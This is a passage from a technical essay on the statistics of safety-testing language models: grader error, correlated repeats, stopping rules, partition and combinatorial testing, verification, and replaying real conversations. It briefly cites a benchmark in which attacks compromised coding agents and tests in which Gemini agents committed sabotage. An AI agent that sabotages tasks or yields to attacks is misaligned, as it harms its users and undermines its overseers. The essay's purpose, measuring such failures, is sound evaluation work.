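If a grader misses half the failures, it takes twice as many tests to have the same chance of detecting a flaw. In the running example, the chance that 10,000 tests reveal the flaw falls from 18% to 9.5%, and a 95% chance requires 300,000 tests. If the grader finds no failures in 10,000 tests, there could still be as many as 6,000 failures a day.

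A tester can measure s by planting known failures among the outputs and counting how many the grader catches. Small samples make this estimate imprecise too. If a grader catches 45 out of 50, its observed sensitivity is 90%, but the exact 95% lower bound is only about 80%. The planted failures also have to resemble the ones the flaw would cause. If the medical chatbot's grader misreads micrograms the same way the chatbot does, s is zero for that flaw, and no number of tests will reveal it.

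Asking the same grader again adds little information. In the settings Zhang and Martinez tested, even unlimited repetition would be equivalent to only 1.04 to 3.13 independent judgments. The correlation between repeated judgments did not appear to depend on the grader's size or family. A person, or a grader that works differently, will probably catch more of what the first grader missed.

Some of the loss in sensitivity comes from ordinary software errors. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026), the scoring script recorded an answer as safe whenever the call to the grading model failed, and it didn't count the failed calls. If 5% of calls fail in a setup like that, s can't exceed 95% even with a perfect grader.

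Graders also flag good answers by mistake. A grader that wrongly flags 1 good answer in 1,000 will raise about ten false alarms in 10,000 tests of the running example, compared with an average of 0.2 real failures. Somebody therefore has to check each flagged answer before counting it as a failure.

The definition of failure can matter as much as how well the grader spots failures. In *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, Broadwater (2026) collected 9,000 answers to safety-related prompts from each of several models and applied three definitions of failure.

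| What counts as a failure | Gemma 3N E4B (Google) | GPT-OSS-20B (OpenAI) |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers only | 5.4% | 1.3% |
| Also answers where the model should have refused | 19.5% | 1.7% |
| Also gibberish | 19.5% | 7.8% |

Gemma looks about four times worse than GPT-OSS under the narrowest definition, eleven times worse under the middle one and two and a half times worse under the broadest. A tester who picks the definition after seeing the results can therefore choose how much worse Gemma looks.

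### Repeats and near-duplicates

The formulas also assume that every test is a fresh draw, which repeated runs of one prompt are not. The formula that made 22 copies count as about one and a third tests extends to many prompts. If each prompt runs m times and ρ is the intraclass correlation, then for estimating an average failure rate n runs in total are worth about

n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With 1,000 prompts run 10 times each and a correlation of 0.5, that is 10,000 / (1 + 9 × 0.5) = 1,818. Running each prompt 100 times would raise it only to 1,980, and it can never exceed 2,000. Writing another 1,000 prompts and running those 10 times each would double it.

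Near-duplicates have the same effect. If a script puts ten different names into each of 1,000 templates, it produces 10,000 prompts, but the templates are the real units, and m is 10.

The correction is often large. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of which people language models mention, collected 20 answers to each of 120 prompts. The correlation between answers to the same prompt was 0.258, so the 2,400 answers gave only as much information as 407 independent ones. *GYROval* (2026), a test of cultural values, used 225 short scenarios at temperature 0, where repeated answers hardly varied. Counting every run as independent would have raised the sample size to 6,750 and made the standard errors look about 5.5 times smaller than they were.

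After a clean result the tester has a further problem, because ρ can't be estimated from a test in which every run passed. The value has to come from somewhere else, such as an earlier version of the model or a more common type of failure. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) also warns that putting n_eff into the formulas for independent tests is only a rough approximation, and recommends a beta-binomial model, which lets the chance of failure vary from prompt to prompt. The choice of method makes a tenfold difference to the bound for 1,000 prompts with ten clean runs each:

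| Method | 95% upper bound | Failures a day at the bound |
|---|---|---|
| Treat all 10,000 runs as independent | 0.03% | 3,000 |
| Beta-binomial model with ρ = 0.5 | 0.10% | 10,000 |
| Rule of three with n_eff = 1,818 | 0.16% | 16,500 |
| Count only the 1,000 prompts | 0.30% | 30,000 |

Counting only the prompts is safe at any level of correlation between runs, provided the prompts are independent draws from real use. The beta-binomial bound is tighter than the bound from n_eff because repeating a prompt helps more with detecting an occasional failure than with estimating the average failure rate. Under this model, ten runs on one prompt are equivalent to about 2.9 new prompts for detection and about 1.8 for estimation.

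Reports sometimes confuse the share of prompts that get a harmful response with the share of responses that are harmful. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* takes an example from Anthropic's model card for Claude 2. The model gave a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal on 4 of 328 prompts, which puts the share of such prompts between 0.33% and 3.09% with 95% confidence. But Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all. The card doesn't report how many of those were harmful, so readers can't calculate the failure rate per response, which is the rate users experience.

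### What repeated runs are good for

Repeating prompts is a good way to find out which ones can cause a failure. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) retested 4,923 prompts that had produced no failures in five runs on Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open-weight model. With up to 150 runs per prompt, 790 of them (16%) produced at least one failure. For Gemma, more runs left the failure rate per answer at 0.63% but raised the number of prompts known to cause failures from 84 to 290. Five runs were enough to estimate the average failure rate, but they found fewer than a third of these prompts.

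The hidden failures were partly predictable. A program that used only the text of Gemma's clean prompts picked out the tenth it rated riskiest. Of these, 7.1% later failed, compared with 3.8% overall. A tester with a limited budget could run those prompts more times.

Broadwater's study compared three runs per prompt with 100 on the same 90 prompts, at temperature 0. With three runs, all four models scored between about 0.77 and 0.99 out of 1. With 100, every model had fewer prompts with a perfect record, and failures appeared in many risk categories that had shown none with three. A companion study, *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (Broadwater, 2026), found that Gemma's failure rate on a fixed set of prompts rose only from 5.5% at temperature 0 to 7.6% at temperature 1, so lowering the temperature doesn't remove the problem. Broadwater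 also checked that the 100 answers were generated separately, because if a provider stores an answer and resends it, 100 runs give no more information than one.

Broadwater's estimates for each prompt settled down after 20 to 50 runs. That is enough for failures that are fairly common on a given prompt. It isn't enough for rare ones, since by the rule of three, 50 clean runs on a prompt still allow an elicitation probability of up to 6%. (Forecasters use elicitation probabilities to estimate failures too rare to appear in a test.)

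Failures by coding agents are more concentrated in particular cases. *V³AST-Bench* (2026) ran each of its attacks on such agents four times. A single run compromised the agent in 46% of cases, and at least one of the four runs did in 55%. If each run had independently had a 46% chance of success, the second figure would have been 91%. Most of the cases that failed within four runs failed on the first, so testing new cases would have been a better use of the budget than repeating the same ones.

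A few runs are usually enough to tell whether a model's answers to a prompt are mostly safe or mostly harmful. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) found that a single answer from Llama 3.1 8B matched the majority verdict of 20 answers 92.5% of the time, and that using three answers raised this to 95%. But a majority verdict is the wrong measure for rare failures, because a prompt that produces one harmful answer in 20 counts as safe.

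Each repeat has to generate new answers rather than regrade old ones. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* reports two runs of the same four model files, with random sampling turned off and one answer per prompt. At most 1 answer in 100 was identical across the runs, and a comparison between two of the models reversed direction. Regrading the old answers gave much the same scores as before, so it did not reveal this instability. The paper's main results use eight answers per prompt instead.

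Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) deliberately combined repeated tries with near-duplicate questions in *Humanity's First Exam*. Their 544 questions are easy for people and come in families of four close variants. The best five of 18 models got 96% to 98% right on a single try. When a model had to be right consistently across repeated tries and variants, those five averaged 86%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%.

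Some fall is inevitable, because a model that gets each question right 97% of the time will get four unrelated questions in a row right 0.97^4 = 89% of the time. The 97% matters to someone who asks one question, while consistency matters to a company that runs the same task thousands of times a day. Neither figure measures how likely the model is to fail in real use, because Kelly and colleagues built the exam from questions that at least one model had already got wrong.

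To decide how to divide a budget between new prompts and repeats, Zhou and colleagues recommend a pilot with two or three runs per problem, which is enough for a first estimate of ρ. They also advise calculating the margin of error by resampling whole problems, with all their runs, instead of pooling the runs.

### When to stop testing

The simplest way to keep the error rate accurate is to fix the number of tests in advance. Littlewood and Wright describe a nuclear reactor whose owner wanted to show that its shutdown software failed less than once in 1,000 demands. The owner could simulate realistic demands, and everyone accepted that they could tell whether the software had handled each one correctly, so s was 1. The plan required 5,000 demands with no failures. For 99% confidence, 4,603 are enough, because 0.999^4,603 = 0.01.

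A tester who is willing to accept some failures can also plan for that, at the cost of a longer test.

| Failures allowed | Demands needed for 99% confidence that p is below 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 4,603 |
| 1 | 6,636 |
| 2 | 8,403 |
| 3 | 10,042 |
| 5 | 13,105 |

The tester must not simply restart the test after a failure. A system that fails on average once in 1,000 demands has a 1% chance of passing the 4,603-demand test, but ten attempts raise its chance of passing at least once to almost 10%. Littlewood and Wright note that a system that never improves will pass if the test is repeated enough times.

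In safety-critical work, the developer has to fix any fault that a test reveals, and the software then has to be tested again. A regulator might treat the repaired software as a new system and ask for another 4,603 clean demands. Littlewood and Wright object that this ignores the failure in the first test. If that failure came on the 1,000th demand, then going by the table, the next test should run for 6,636 − 1,000 = 5,636 demands.

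But if the failure comes on the last demand of the first test, the same calculation oddly requires only 2,033 more demands, less than half the original number. Littlewood and Wright prefer to set the target as a high chance of no failures over a stated number of future demands, which requires a prior belief about p. If that target initially requires about the same 4,600 clean demands, the test after a failure is longer than the first one, however late the failure came.

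Neither calculation allows for a repair that makes things worse. Daniels and Tudor take the stricter view that any change to the software restarts the count unless the developer can justify keeping the earlier results. They add that 10,000 hours without a failure is much better evidence than 10,000 hours with ten failures, all since fixed, even though both leave the software with no known defects. They would expect the next 10,000 hours to reveal different defects in the second case.

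For AI models the strict view seems right, because retraining changes weights that affect every input, and even a new line in the system prompt affects every conversation. A cautious tester would use the larger of the original number and the number from the table. The inputs should also be new. A developer who has just repaired a model until it passes a set of 10,000 inputs will learn very little about p by running them again. The old inputs are still useful for checking that the repair worked.

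### Looking at the results early

A fixed number of tests can be more than needed when the answer becomes clear early, and most testers look at results as they come in. But each look gives a bad model another chance to pass. Suppose a tester will accept a model after 4,603 demands with no failures, but if there is a failure, will extend the test to 6,636 demands and accept the model if it fails only once in total. A model that fails on average once in 1,000 demands would have a 1% chance of passing under either rule alone, but has a 1.6% chance under the two together. Each further extension raises that chance.

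Anytime-valid methods avoid this by treating a test as a series of bets. The tester starts with 1 unit of imaginary money and bets against the claim they hope to disprove, at odds that would give no expected profit if the claim were true. The chance of the money ever reaching 1/α would then be at most α, however often the tester checks the results. For 99% confidence, α is 0.01, and the tester can stop as soon as the money reaches 100.

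A tester can test the claim that p is at least 1 in 1,000 by betting that it is really 1 in 4,000. Each pass multiplies the tester's money by 0.99975/0.999, or about 1.00075, and each failure multiplies it by 0.00025/0.001, or 0.25.

| Failures seen | Tests needed, number fixed in advance | Tests needed, looking after every test |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,603 | 6,137 |
| 1 | 6,636 | 7,985 |
| 2 | 8,403 | 9,833 |

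The extra tests let the tester look at the results at any time and continue after a failure, as long as nobody changes the model along the way. A tester who would reject the model at the first failure doesn't need the extra tests. They can bet that p is zero, so that each pass multiplies the money by 1/0.999 and a single failure reduces it to zero. The money reaches 100 after 4,603 passes, the same number as in the fixed plan.

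These calculations assume that the inputs are random draws from real use, but auditors often choose each case based on the last result. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) extends the betting method to such audits. The auditor bets against the claim that every sizeable group of inputs meets a target success rate, and fails the model if the winnings get high enough. To pass the model, the auditor must instead disprove the claim that their own search will converge on a weak group within a budget of m tests.

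An auditor can fail a model at any point, but Zhou, Vossler and colleagues proved that no valid method can have more than an α chance of passing a model before test m, even if the model is sound.

In simulations, an auditor who already knew where the weakness lay could expose it in as few as 15 to 25 cases. The method was also tested on an AI system that extracts facts such as housing problems and drug use from clinical notes. The system agreed with human readers 88% of the time overall, but agreement ranged from 58% to 100% across 28 categories. The adaptive auditor, which wasn't given the categories, learned to concentrate on the weak ones.

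How much a pass means depends on how well the auditor searched. Auditors who followed fixed sampling plans often passed simulated models that had a real weakness. The experiments also covered only weak groups that made up at least 5% of inputs, and a trigger that appears in 1 query in 50,000 is 2,500 times rarer than that. An adaptive auditor seeks out hard cases, so the share of cases that fail doesn't estimate p in real use.

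## Choosing between exhaustive and sampled tests

Unlike the methods described so far, an exhaustive test leaves no input untested. It requires a list of all the inputs, which is impractical for a chatbot. With 100,000 tokens to choose from, there are 100,000^20 = 10^100 possible prompts of 20 tokens. Trying them all at a billion prompts a second would take about 3 × 10^83 years. Excluding gibberish would remove most of these prompts but still leave too many to test. If only ten tokens made sense at each position, there would still be 10^20 prompts, which would take about 3,000 years to try at the same rate.

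A form or template can limit the possible prompts to a number small enough to test exhaustively. Suppose a nurse uses a hospital's medical chatbot through a form, picking one of 50 drugs, 20 doses, 10 age bands and 10 levels of kidney function. The software inserts the choices into a fixed prompt and starts a fresh session each time. That makes 50 × 20 × 10 × 10 = 100,000 possible prompts, and the developer can try every one. If the form also had a free-text box for notes, there would be too many possible prompts to test them all.

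Running every prompt once is not exhaustive if the model's answers to the same prompt vary. Bertolino and Strigini (1996), in *On the use of testability measures for dependability assessment*, count a program as correct on an input only if it always handles that input correctly, which a single run can't show. Suppose 20 of the 100,000 prompts each have a 5% chance of producing a failure on each run. One pass through the set has a 1 − 0.95^20 = 64% chance of producing at least one failure, and on average it reveals one of the 20 prompts. It takes 59 passes, or 5.9 million runs, to have a 95% chance of catching a particular one of these prompts, and 117 passes to have a 95% chance of catching all 20.

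The developer can avoid most of this by turning off random sampling, as long as the hospital's version has it turned off too. Rounding differences may still cause some variation.

### Testing part of a finite set

Now suppose the 20 prompts fail every time, and the developer tests 10,000 different prompts from the 100,000. Each failing prompt has a 90% chance of being left out, so the chance of missing all 20 is about 0.9^20 = 12%. The test therefore has about an 88% chance of finding at least one failure.

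| Prompts tested | Chance of finding at least one of 20 failing prompts | Average number found | Chance of finding the failure if only one prompt fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 18% | 0.2 | 1% |
| 10,000 | 88% | 2 | 10% |
| 14,000 | 95% | 2.8 | 14% |
| 50,000 | 99.9999% | 10 | 50% |
| 100,000 | 100% | 20 | 100% |

If a developer tests 10,000 of 100,000 prompts and finds no failures, they can conclude with 95% confidence that at most 28 of the untested prompts would fail. After 50,000 prompts without a failure, that limit falls to four. To rule out even one failing prompt with 95% confidence, the developer has to test about 95,000, so they may as well test them all.

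### When the full test is worth ten times the cost

The sample is usually enough if the developer only wants to know whether the model has a problem of this size, since one failure is reason to hold back the release. But it's a poor guide to repairs, because it finds two of the 20 failing prompts on average, and blocking those two leaves the other 18 in place.

With a full test, the developer also doesn't need to know the deployment distribution if no prompt ever fails, because the failure probability is then zero whichever prompts nurses use most. If some prompts do fail, the developer can add up those prompts' shares of use to get the exact failure probability.

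Suppose each test costs 5 cents to run and grade, and finding any failure leads the developer to find and repair the rest. Testing 10,000 prompts costs $500, and testing all 100,000 costs $5,000. The extra $4,500 removes a 12% chance of missing the flaw, so it pays for itself if the flaw would cost the hospital more than about $37,000. If there is only a 1 in 10 chance that the model has such a flaw, the threshold is $370,000. If only one prompt fails, the sample misses it 90% of the time, and the thresholds drop to $5,000 and $50,000.

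The number of queries users send also matters. If many hospitals used the form and sent it 10 million queries a day, spread evenly over the prompts, users would try every prompt within about three hours. Each failing prompt would come up 100 times a day. If testers had skipped 90,000 prompts, nurses would be the first to run them.

Bertolino and Strigini (1998), in *Assessing the risk due to software faults*, made a related argument about products with very heavy use. A million cars that each make 300 trips a year for ten years make 3 billion trips. Even if a critical system fails only once in a billion trips, the chance that none of the cars' systems will fail is 5%. For such products they suggest estimating the probability that the software has no faults at all, because the chance that it never fails is at least that high, however long it is used. An exhaustive test can support such a claim,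 but a sampled test of ordinary size cannot.

The full test needs a good grader, since one that recognises 90% of failures would find only 18 of the 20 on average. A sensible plan is to shuffle the 100,000 prompts and test them in that order, so that the first 10,000 are a random sample. If the grader finds no failures in them, the developer can decide whether to pay for the other 90,000, and the tests already run will count towards the full test.

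### Dividing the inputs into classes

When the full set of inputs is too large to test, a tester can use partition testing, which means dividing the inputs into classes, such as drugs or languages, and testing some from each. This guarantees that no class goes untested, but it is certain to find a flaw only if every input in some class fails. Hamlet and Taylor (1990) pointed out in *Partition Testing Does Not Inspire Confidence* that if the classes were perfect, so that either every input in a class failed or none did, passing the tests would prove the program correct, but testers can't count on having such classes in practice.

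With ordinary, mixed classes, the probability of detection is

1 − (1 − θ₁)^n₁ × (1 − θ₂)^n₂ × …,

where θ₁ is the share of inputs in class 1 that fail, n₁ is the number of tests in that class, and so on. Most testers would expect this to beat random testing comfortably. But when Duran and Ntafos compared the two in simulations in 1984, with 25 or 50 classes and one test in each, they found hardly any difference. Hamlet and Taylor varied the assumptions of that model and got much the same result, with random testing always at least 80% as effective. In one case, 32 random tests matched 25 partition tests, and the random ones need no work to design the classes.

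Weyuker and Jeng found in 1991 that partition testing does well when it groups the failing inputs in a class where they are dense. It can be many times worse than random testing when the failing inputs are thinly spread through classes that get few tests (summarised in Chen, Tse and Yu, 2001, *Proportional sampling strategy*).

The hospital form example shows how large the difference can be. There are again 20 failing prompts, and the budget allows 100 tests, one for each of 100 classes.

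| How the developer chooses the 100 tests | Where the 20 failing prompts are | Chance of finding a failure |
|---|---|---|
| At random from all 100,000 prompts | Anywhere | 2.0% |
| One from each of 100 equal classes | Spread over 20 classes | 2.0% |
| One from each of 100 equal classes | All in one class | 2.0% |
| One from each of 99 classes of 40 prompts, and one from the other 96,040 | All in one small class | 50% |
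| The same 100 classes | All in the large class | 0.02% |

The partition makes almost no difference when the classes are equal in size, even if all the failures are in one class. When the classes differ in size, partition testing can be 25 times better than random testing or about 100 times worse, depending on whether the failures cluster in the classes that the developer tests more heavily than their size justifies.

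Hamlet and Taylor reached the same conclusion, and some of their simulations show how good the tester's guesses have to be. In these, they set up 24 classes that random tests would seldom reach. Partition testing was clearly better when each class had at least a 1% chance of failing on every input, but random testing did better when the chance was 0.1%. They recommended concentrating on code that there is some reason to suspect, such as a routine with a history of failures, a late design change, or something that makes its own programmer uneasy. For an AI model, the equivalents might be subjects on which an earlier version failed and languages that are rare in the training data.

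The safe choice for a tester with no such suspicions is to allocate tests to each class in proportion to its size. Chen and colleagues describe a proof that this is never worse than random testing, wherever the failures are, and that no other allocation has that guarantee. In a trial on programs with planted errors, the version that divides the inputs into as many equal classes as there are tests beat random testing by only 7.5% on average and 27% at best. For the unequal classes in the table, proportional allocation would give about 96 of the 100 tests to the large class and leave nearly all the small ones untested, so the tester would avoid the risk but also lose most of the 50% chance.

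### Covering combinations of factors

Some failures occur only when two or more conditions are present at once. A chatbot might read micrograms correctly in typed questions and milligrams correctly in photographs of labels, but misread micrograms in photographs. Combinatorial testing looks for these failures by including every combination of two factors, or of three or more, in at least one test.

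Suppose the tester of a more open version of the chatbot lists four factors with three values each. That gives 3^4 = 81 combinations, but nine tests can cover every pair of values from different factors.

| Test | Unit | Language | Session | Question arrives as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Micrograms | English | New | Typed text |
| 2 | Micrograms | Spanish | Short | Speech |
| 3 | Micrograms | Polish | Long | Photograph |
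| 4 | Milligrams | English | Short | Photograph |
| 5 | Milligrams | Spanish | Long | Typed text |
| 6 | Milligrams | Polish | New | Speech |
| 7 | Grams | English | Long | Speech |
| 8 | Grams | Spanish | New | Photograph |
| 9 | Grams | Polish | Short | Typed text |

Four factors make six pairs, and each pair has 3 × 3 = 9 combinations of values, for 54 in all. Each test covers six of these combinations, so nine tests are just enough to cover them all. The failure on photographs of micrograms would appear in test 3.

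The nine tests cover only 36 of the 4 × 27 = 108 triples. If the model fails only on micrograms in Spanish in a long session, all nine tests miss the failure. Covering every triple takes 27 tests.

The savings grow quickly with the number of factors. *Practical Combinatorial Testing* (Kuhn, Kacker and Lei, 2010), a guide from the US standards agency NIST, gives the example of a word processor with ten on-off text settings. Testing every combination of all ten would take 1,024 tests, but 13 tests cover every combination of any three settings.

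The case for stopping at two or three factors rests on failure data. In a NASA database system, a single value triggered 67% of the failures, combinations of up to two values triggered 93%, and combinations of up to three triggered 98%. No failure in any system NIST studied needed a combination of more than six. Kuhn and colleagues warn that testing only pairs may miss 10% to 40% of bugs, or more. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* calls tests of all four-way to six-way combinations "effectively exhaustive", but adds that they are not guaranteed to find every defect.

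Those figures come from conventional software, where a bug often sits behind explicit conditions in the code, such as pressure below 10 and volume above 300. AI models don't have such conditions, so we have less reason to expect a failing pair to fail every time. If photographs of micrograms cause an error with only 1 wording in 20, test 3 will find it 5% of the time, so the tester needs to run each row with many different wordings.

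Wan and Wang (2026), in *M3-Test*, checked how much such tests miss by running all the combinations. They gave four models 1,500 questions about images, and altered each image in five ways (such as blur) and each question in five ways (such as typing errors), each at four strengths, which makes 400 joint conditions per question. They then took the questions that a model answered correctly in the original form and with each change alone. For two versions of Alibaba's Qwen model, 26–29% of these questions failed under at least one joint condition, although fewer than 0.6% of the joint tests failed.

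Sets of 25 tests that covered every pair of factors found only 53–57% of the affected questions. Testing the strongest changes first found 65–68%, and an order learned from other models' failures found about 80%. The strongest changes were not always the most harmful, since 11–14% of the questions that passed all the maximum-strength combinations failed at some weaker one. Most of these failures were real, since about 90% recurred when Wan and Wang ran them again.

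Testers can also predict results for combinations they haven't run. With three kinds of image distortion at six levels each, including zero, there are 216 combinations, and 125 of them involve all three distortions. If the model is right 90%, 80% and 70% of the time under each distortion alone, and the effects are independent, it should be right about 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 50% of the time under all three. The effects are often not independent, so *TestifAI* (Arif, Botoeva and Hartung, 2026) trains a small model on the results for single distortions and pairs. The small model's predictions of average accuracy under three or four distortions had an error below 7%, and using them cut the number of runs by 60–80%. They are accurate enough to find weak conditions, but far too coarse to find a failure that appears once in 50,000 queries.

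### Proving a property for a region of inputs

Formal verification replaces tests with a mathematical proof that a property holds for every input in a stated region, even if the region contains infinitely many. One way is to pass ranges of numbers through the network instead of single numbers.

Suppose a tiny network has two inputs, x between 0.9 and 1.1 and y between 0.4 and 0.6. One neuron calculates 2x − y, which lies between 1.2 and 1.8. Another calculates x − y, which lies between 0.3 and 0.7. The output is the first minus the second, so it lies between 1.2 − 0.7 = 0.5 and 1.8 − 0.3 = 1.5. If the safety requirement is that the output stays below 2, the upper bound of 1.5 proves that the network meets it for every x and y in these ranges.

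If the output is required to stay above 0.8, the method fails to verify this, even though it is true. The two y terms cancel, so the output equals x and never falls below 0.9. The method misses this because it does not account for both neurons depending on the same inputs. A verifier can recover the lost precision by tracking such dependencies or by splitting the region into smaller pieces, but the work can grow very quickly with the size of the network.

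In 2017 the Reluplex tool proved properties of drone collision-avoidance networks with 300 neurons each. By 2022 the annual competition for such tools included an image classifier with 138 million weights, but the properties concerned small changes to individual photographs, so each photograph needed its own proof. Leading language models have thousands of times as many weights, and "never gives dangerous advice" is hard to write as a condition on a network's output.

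Bertolino and Strigini noted in 1998 that even a correct proof applies to a mathematical description of the program, not to the machine that runs it. They thought claims of perfection were plausible for very simple programs, such as one that compares a sensor reading with a threshold, or for one specific kind of failure that a proof rules out. The hospital could add a small program that compares every dose the chatbot recommends with a table of maximum doses and blocks any that are too high, though it wouldn't catch doses that are too low. The developer could prove that this program works, or test it exhaustively, whatever the model does.

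### Coverage scores and failure rates

Partition and combinatorial tests both produce coverage scores, such as "100% of classes" or "all pairs". These scores don't give a failure rate, because a class that makes up 1% of the test may make up 80% of real use, or the reverse.

Suppose a tester runs 1,000 questions in each of three classes, and two hospitals plan to use the model.

| Class | Failures in 1,000 tests | Share of use, general hospital | Share of use, children's hospital |
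|---|---|---|---|
| Routine adult doses | 1 | 95% | 10% |
| Unusual units | 20 | 4% | 10% |
| Children's doses | 79 | 1% | 80% |

Coverage is 100% of classes, and 100 of the 3,000 tests failed, or 3.3%. That figure is wrong for both hospitals. Weighting each class by its use gives

0.95 × 0.001 + 0.04 × 0.020 + 0.01 × 0.079 = 0.25%

for the general hospital and 6.5% for the children's hospital.

A clean result has the same problem. According to Hamlet and Taylor, if partition testing is about as good as random testing, one clean test in each of 100 classes gives high confidence only that the program fails less than about 1 time in 25. The evidence may be even weaker. In the earlier example where all the failing prompts were in the large class, 100 partition tests had the same chance of finding a failure as one random test, so applying the rule of three with n = 100 would overstate the evidence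 about a hundredfold.

*Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability* (Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues, 1998) showed that the best method for finding failures doesn't always produce the most reliable program. For example, one test might find ten flaws that each affect 1 query in 10 million, while another finds a single flaw that affects 1 in 50,000. At 10 million queries a day, fixing the ten flaws prevents ten failures a day, and fixing the single flaw prevents 200. Tests drawn from real use tend to find the common flaws first, but Hamlet and Taylor thought that testing targeted classes of inputs was the only way to look for rare but catastrophic flaws.

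Newer coverage scores also need evidence of what they predict. *Prompt Coverage Adequacy* (2026) introduces a score for programs that a language model writes from a description. The score uses the model's attention, the mechanism that weighs each part of a text, to estimate how well tests cover the description's requirements. Tests guided by it found over 30% more faults than tests guided by ordinary code coverage. That's a good reason to use the score to find bugs, but the result doesn't measure how often users would encounter the bugs that remain.

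### One set of tests for several environments

The same 3,000 tests served both hospitals in the example because the tester could weight the results differently for each. Wu, Sima and Szpankowski (2026) worked out the limits of this approach in *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests*. The tester draws inputs from one shared distribution q. To estimate the failure rate in environment i, they multiply each result by pᵢ(x)/q(x), where pᵢ(x) is how common input x is in that environment. Children's doses make up a third of the tests, so a failure on one gets a weight of 0.80/0.333 = 2.4 for the children's hospital and 0.03 for the general one.

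To estimate the rates in m environments to within ε, with at most a δ chance that any of them is further off, the number of tests needed is on the order of

(1 + V) × ln(m/δ) / ε².

V measures how poorly the shared distribution fits its worst-fitting environment. Testing each of the m environments separately takes on the order of m × ln(m/δ) / ε² tests, so sharing tests reduces the number by a factor of about m/(1 + V). If 1,000 hospitals have different mixes of the same three classes of questions, and the questions within each class are alike everywhere, then 1 + V is at most 3 and sharing reduces the number of tests by a factor of more than 300, ignoring constants. If the hospitals have no questions in common, 1 + V is 1,000 and sharing doesn't reduce the number of tests.

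The method is better suited to measuring average performance than rare failures, because 1/ε² grows quickly as the error ε shrinks. It is 10,000 when ε is 1 percentage point, but 2.5 billion when ε is 1 in 50,000. The tester also has to know each environment's mix of inputs.

Wu and colleagues proved that exact correctness is much harder to certify. A tester who can only query the model, and knows nothing about where its errors might be, cannot reliably distinguish a model with no failing inputs from a model with one, even after trying a quarter of all possible inputs. On the hospital form, 25,000 tests would find a single failing prompt only a quarter of the time.

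The result changes if testers know something about the model's structure. Wu and colleagues give the example of parity functions, which check whether a chosen set of bits contains an odd number of ones. Any two different parity functions disagree on exactly half of all inputs, so ten random tests would miss a wrong one only about once in 1,000 tries. Testers have no assurance that a language model's errors are spread out like that.

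## Drawing test inputs that represent real use

Because a language model's errors may cluster on a few kinds of input, the failure rate a test measures depends heavily on where the inputs came from. Many safety tests use prompts written by hand or chosen for their difficulty. OpenAI, for example, tests its models on "challenging prompts", which are real conversations that earlier models handled badly. Its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model, warns that error rates on these prompts don't represent average traffic.

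The gap can be very large. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) gives both kinds of rate for GPT-5.4, which OpenAI released in March 2026.

| Type of disallowed answer | Failures on challenging prompts | Failures per 100,000 replies in real use | Ratio of the two rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graphic violence | 16.9% | 13.7 | 1,200 |
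| Harassment | 21.0% | 63.4 | 330 |
| Sexual content | 6.7% | 110.2 | 61 |
| Help with non-violent crime | 0% | 11.4 | 0 |
| Extremism | 0% | 4.6 | 0 |

Multiplying the first column by a single factor would not give the second. On the challenging prompts, GPT-5.4 produced graphic violence two and a half times as often as sexual content, but in real use sexual content was eight times as common as graphic violence. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* treats representative inputs as a separate requirement from sample size, since adding more hard prompts only gives a more precise estimate of the failure rate on hard prompts, not the rate in real use.

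A test's setting can also change the rate. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) cites tests of Google's Gemini agents in which more realistic environments and fewer nudges to misbehave cut measured sabotage to near zero.

Challenging prompts are still much better than random sampling for finding flaws. To find one reply containing graphic violence, a tester would have to read, on average, about 7,300 random replies from GPT-5.4's real use, but only about six replies to challenging prompts.

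### Reweighting by use

Weighting each class of input by its use, as with the general and children's hospitals, can also correct for having tested too many hard questions. Suppose the tester of the medical chatbot asks 500 questions about doses in milligrams, of which one fails, and 500 about doses in micrograms, of which 25 fail. Overall 26 of 1,000 tests fail, or 2.6%. In the hospital where microgram questions make up 1 in 1,000 queries, the estimated failure rate is

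0.999 × 0.002 + 0.001 × 0.05 = 0.205%,

about a thirteenth of the raw figure.

This estimate is very uncertain because 98% of it comes from a single failure on a milligram question. Without that failure, the estimate would have been 0.005%, 41 times lower. The 500 microgram questions made up half the test but added almost no information about the overall rate. They were, however, an excellent way to find the microgram flaw. A random sample of 1,000 of the hospital's queries would have had only a 5% chance of exposing it.

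Reweighting also requires the test questions in each class to resemble the ones users ask. Challenging prompts don't, because OpenAI chose them from prompts that had caused trouble. Williams and colleagues tried to correct for this by fitting a curve for each category that related three earlier models' scores on challenging prompts to their failure rates in real use. For help with non-violent crime, the curve predicted that GPT-5.4 would fail 0.7 times per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 11.4.

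### Replaying past conversations

A tester can avoid the need for weights by drawing the inputs from real use, where each kind of question turns up as often as users ask it. OpenAI does this by replaying old conversations with a new model, a method it calls Deployment Simulation. It has five steps:

1. Pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to and including that message (the prefix) and discard the rest.
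2. Have the new model write the next reply, in conditions as close as possible to those of the live product.
3. Search the new replies automatically for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
4. Add any new kinds to the list, fix the instructions for the model that grades each one, and count the failures. If 40 of 200,000 replies fail, the forecast is 20 per 100,000.
5. After release, run the same graders on real traffic. Check whether the list missed anything important, whether each rate moved in the predicted direction, and how close the forecasts were.

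Keeping the graders fixed prevents anyone from changing the definition of a failure after seeing the results, but the graders can still be wrong. A grader that misses half the failures before release will probably miss about half afterward too, so a forecast can match the measured rate even when both are far too low.

The method replays one reply at a time, so it can't show how a user would have responded to the new model's answer. In preliminary experiments, Williams and colleagues found no meaningful improvement from simulating several turns.

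### How good the forecasts were

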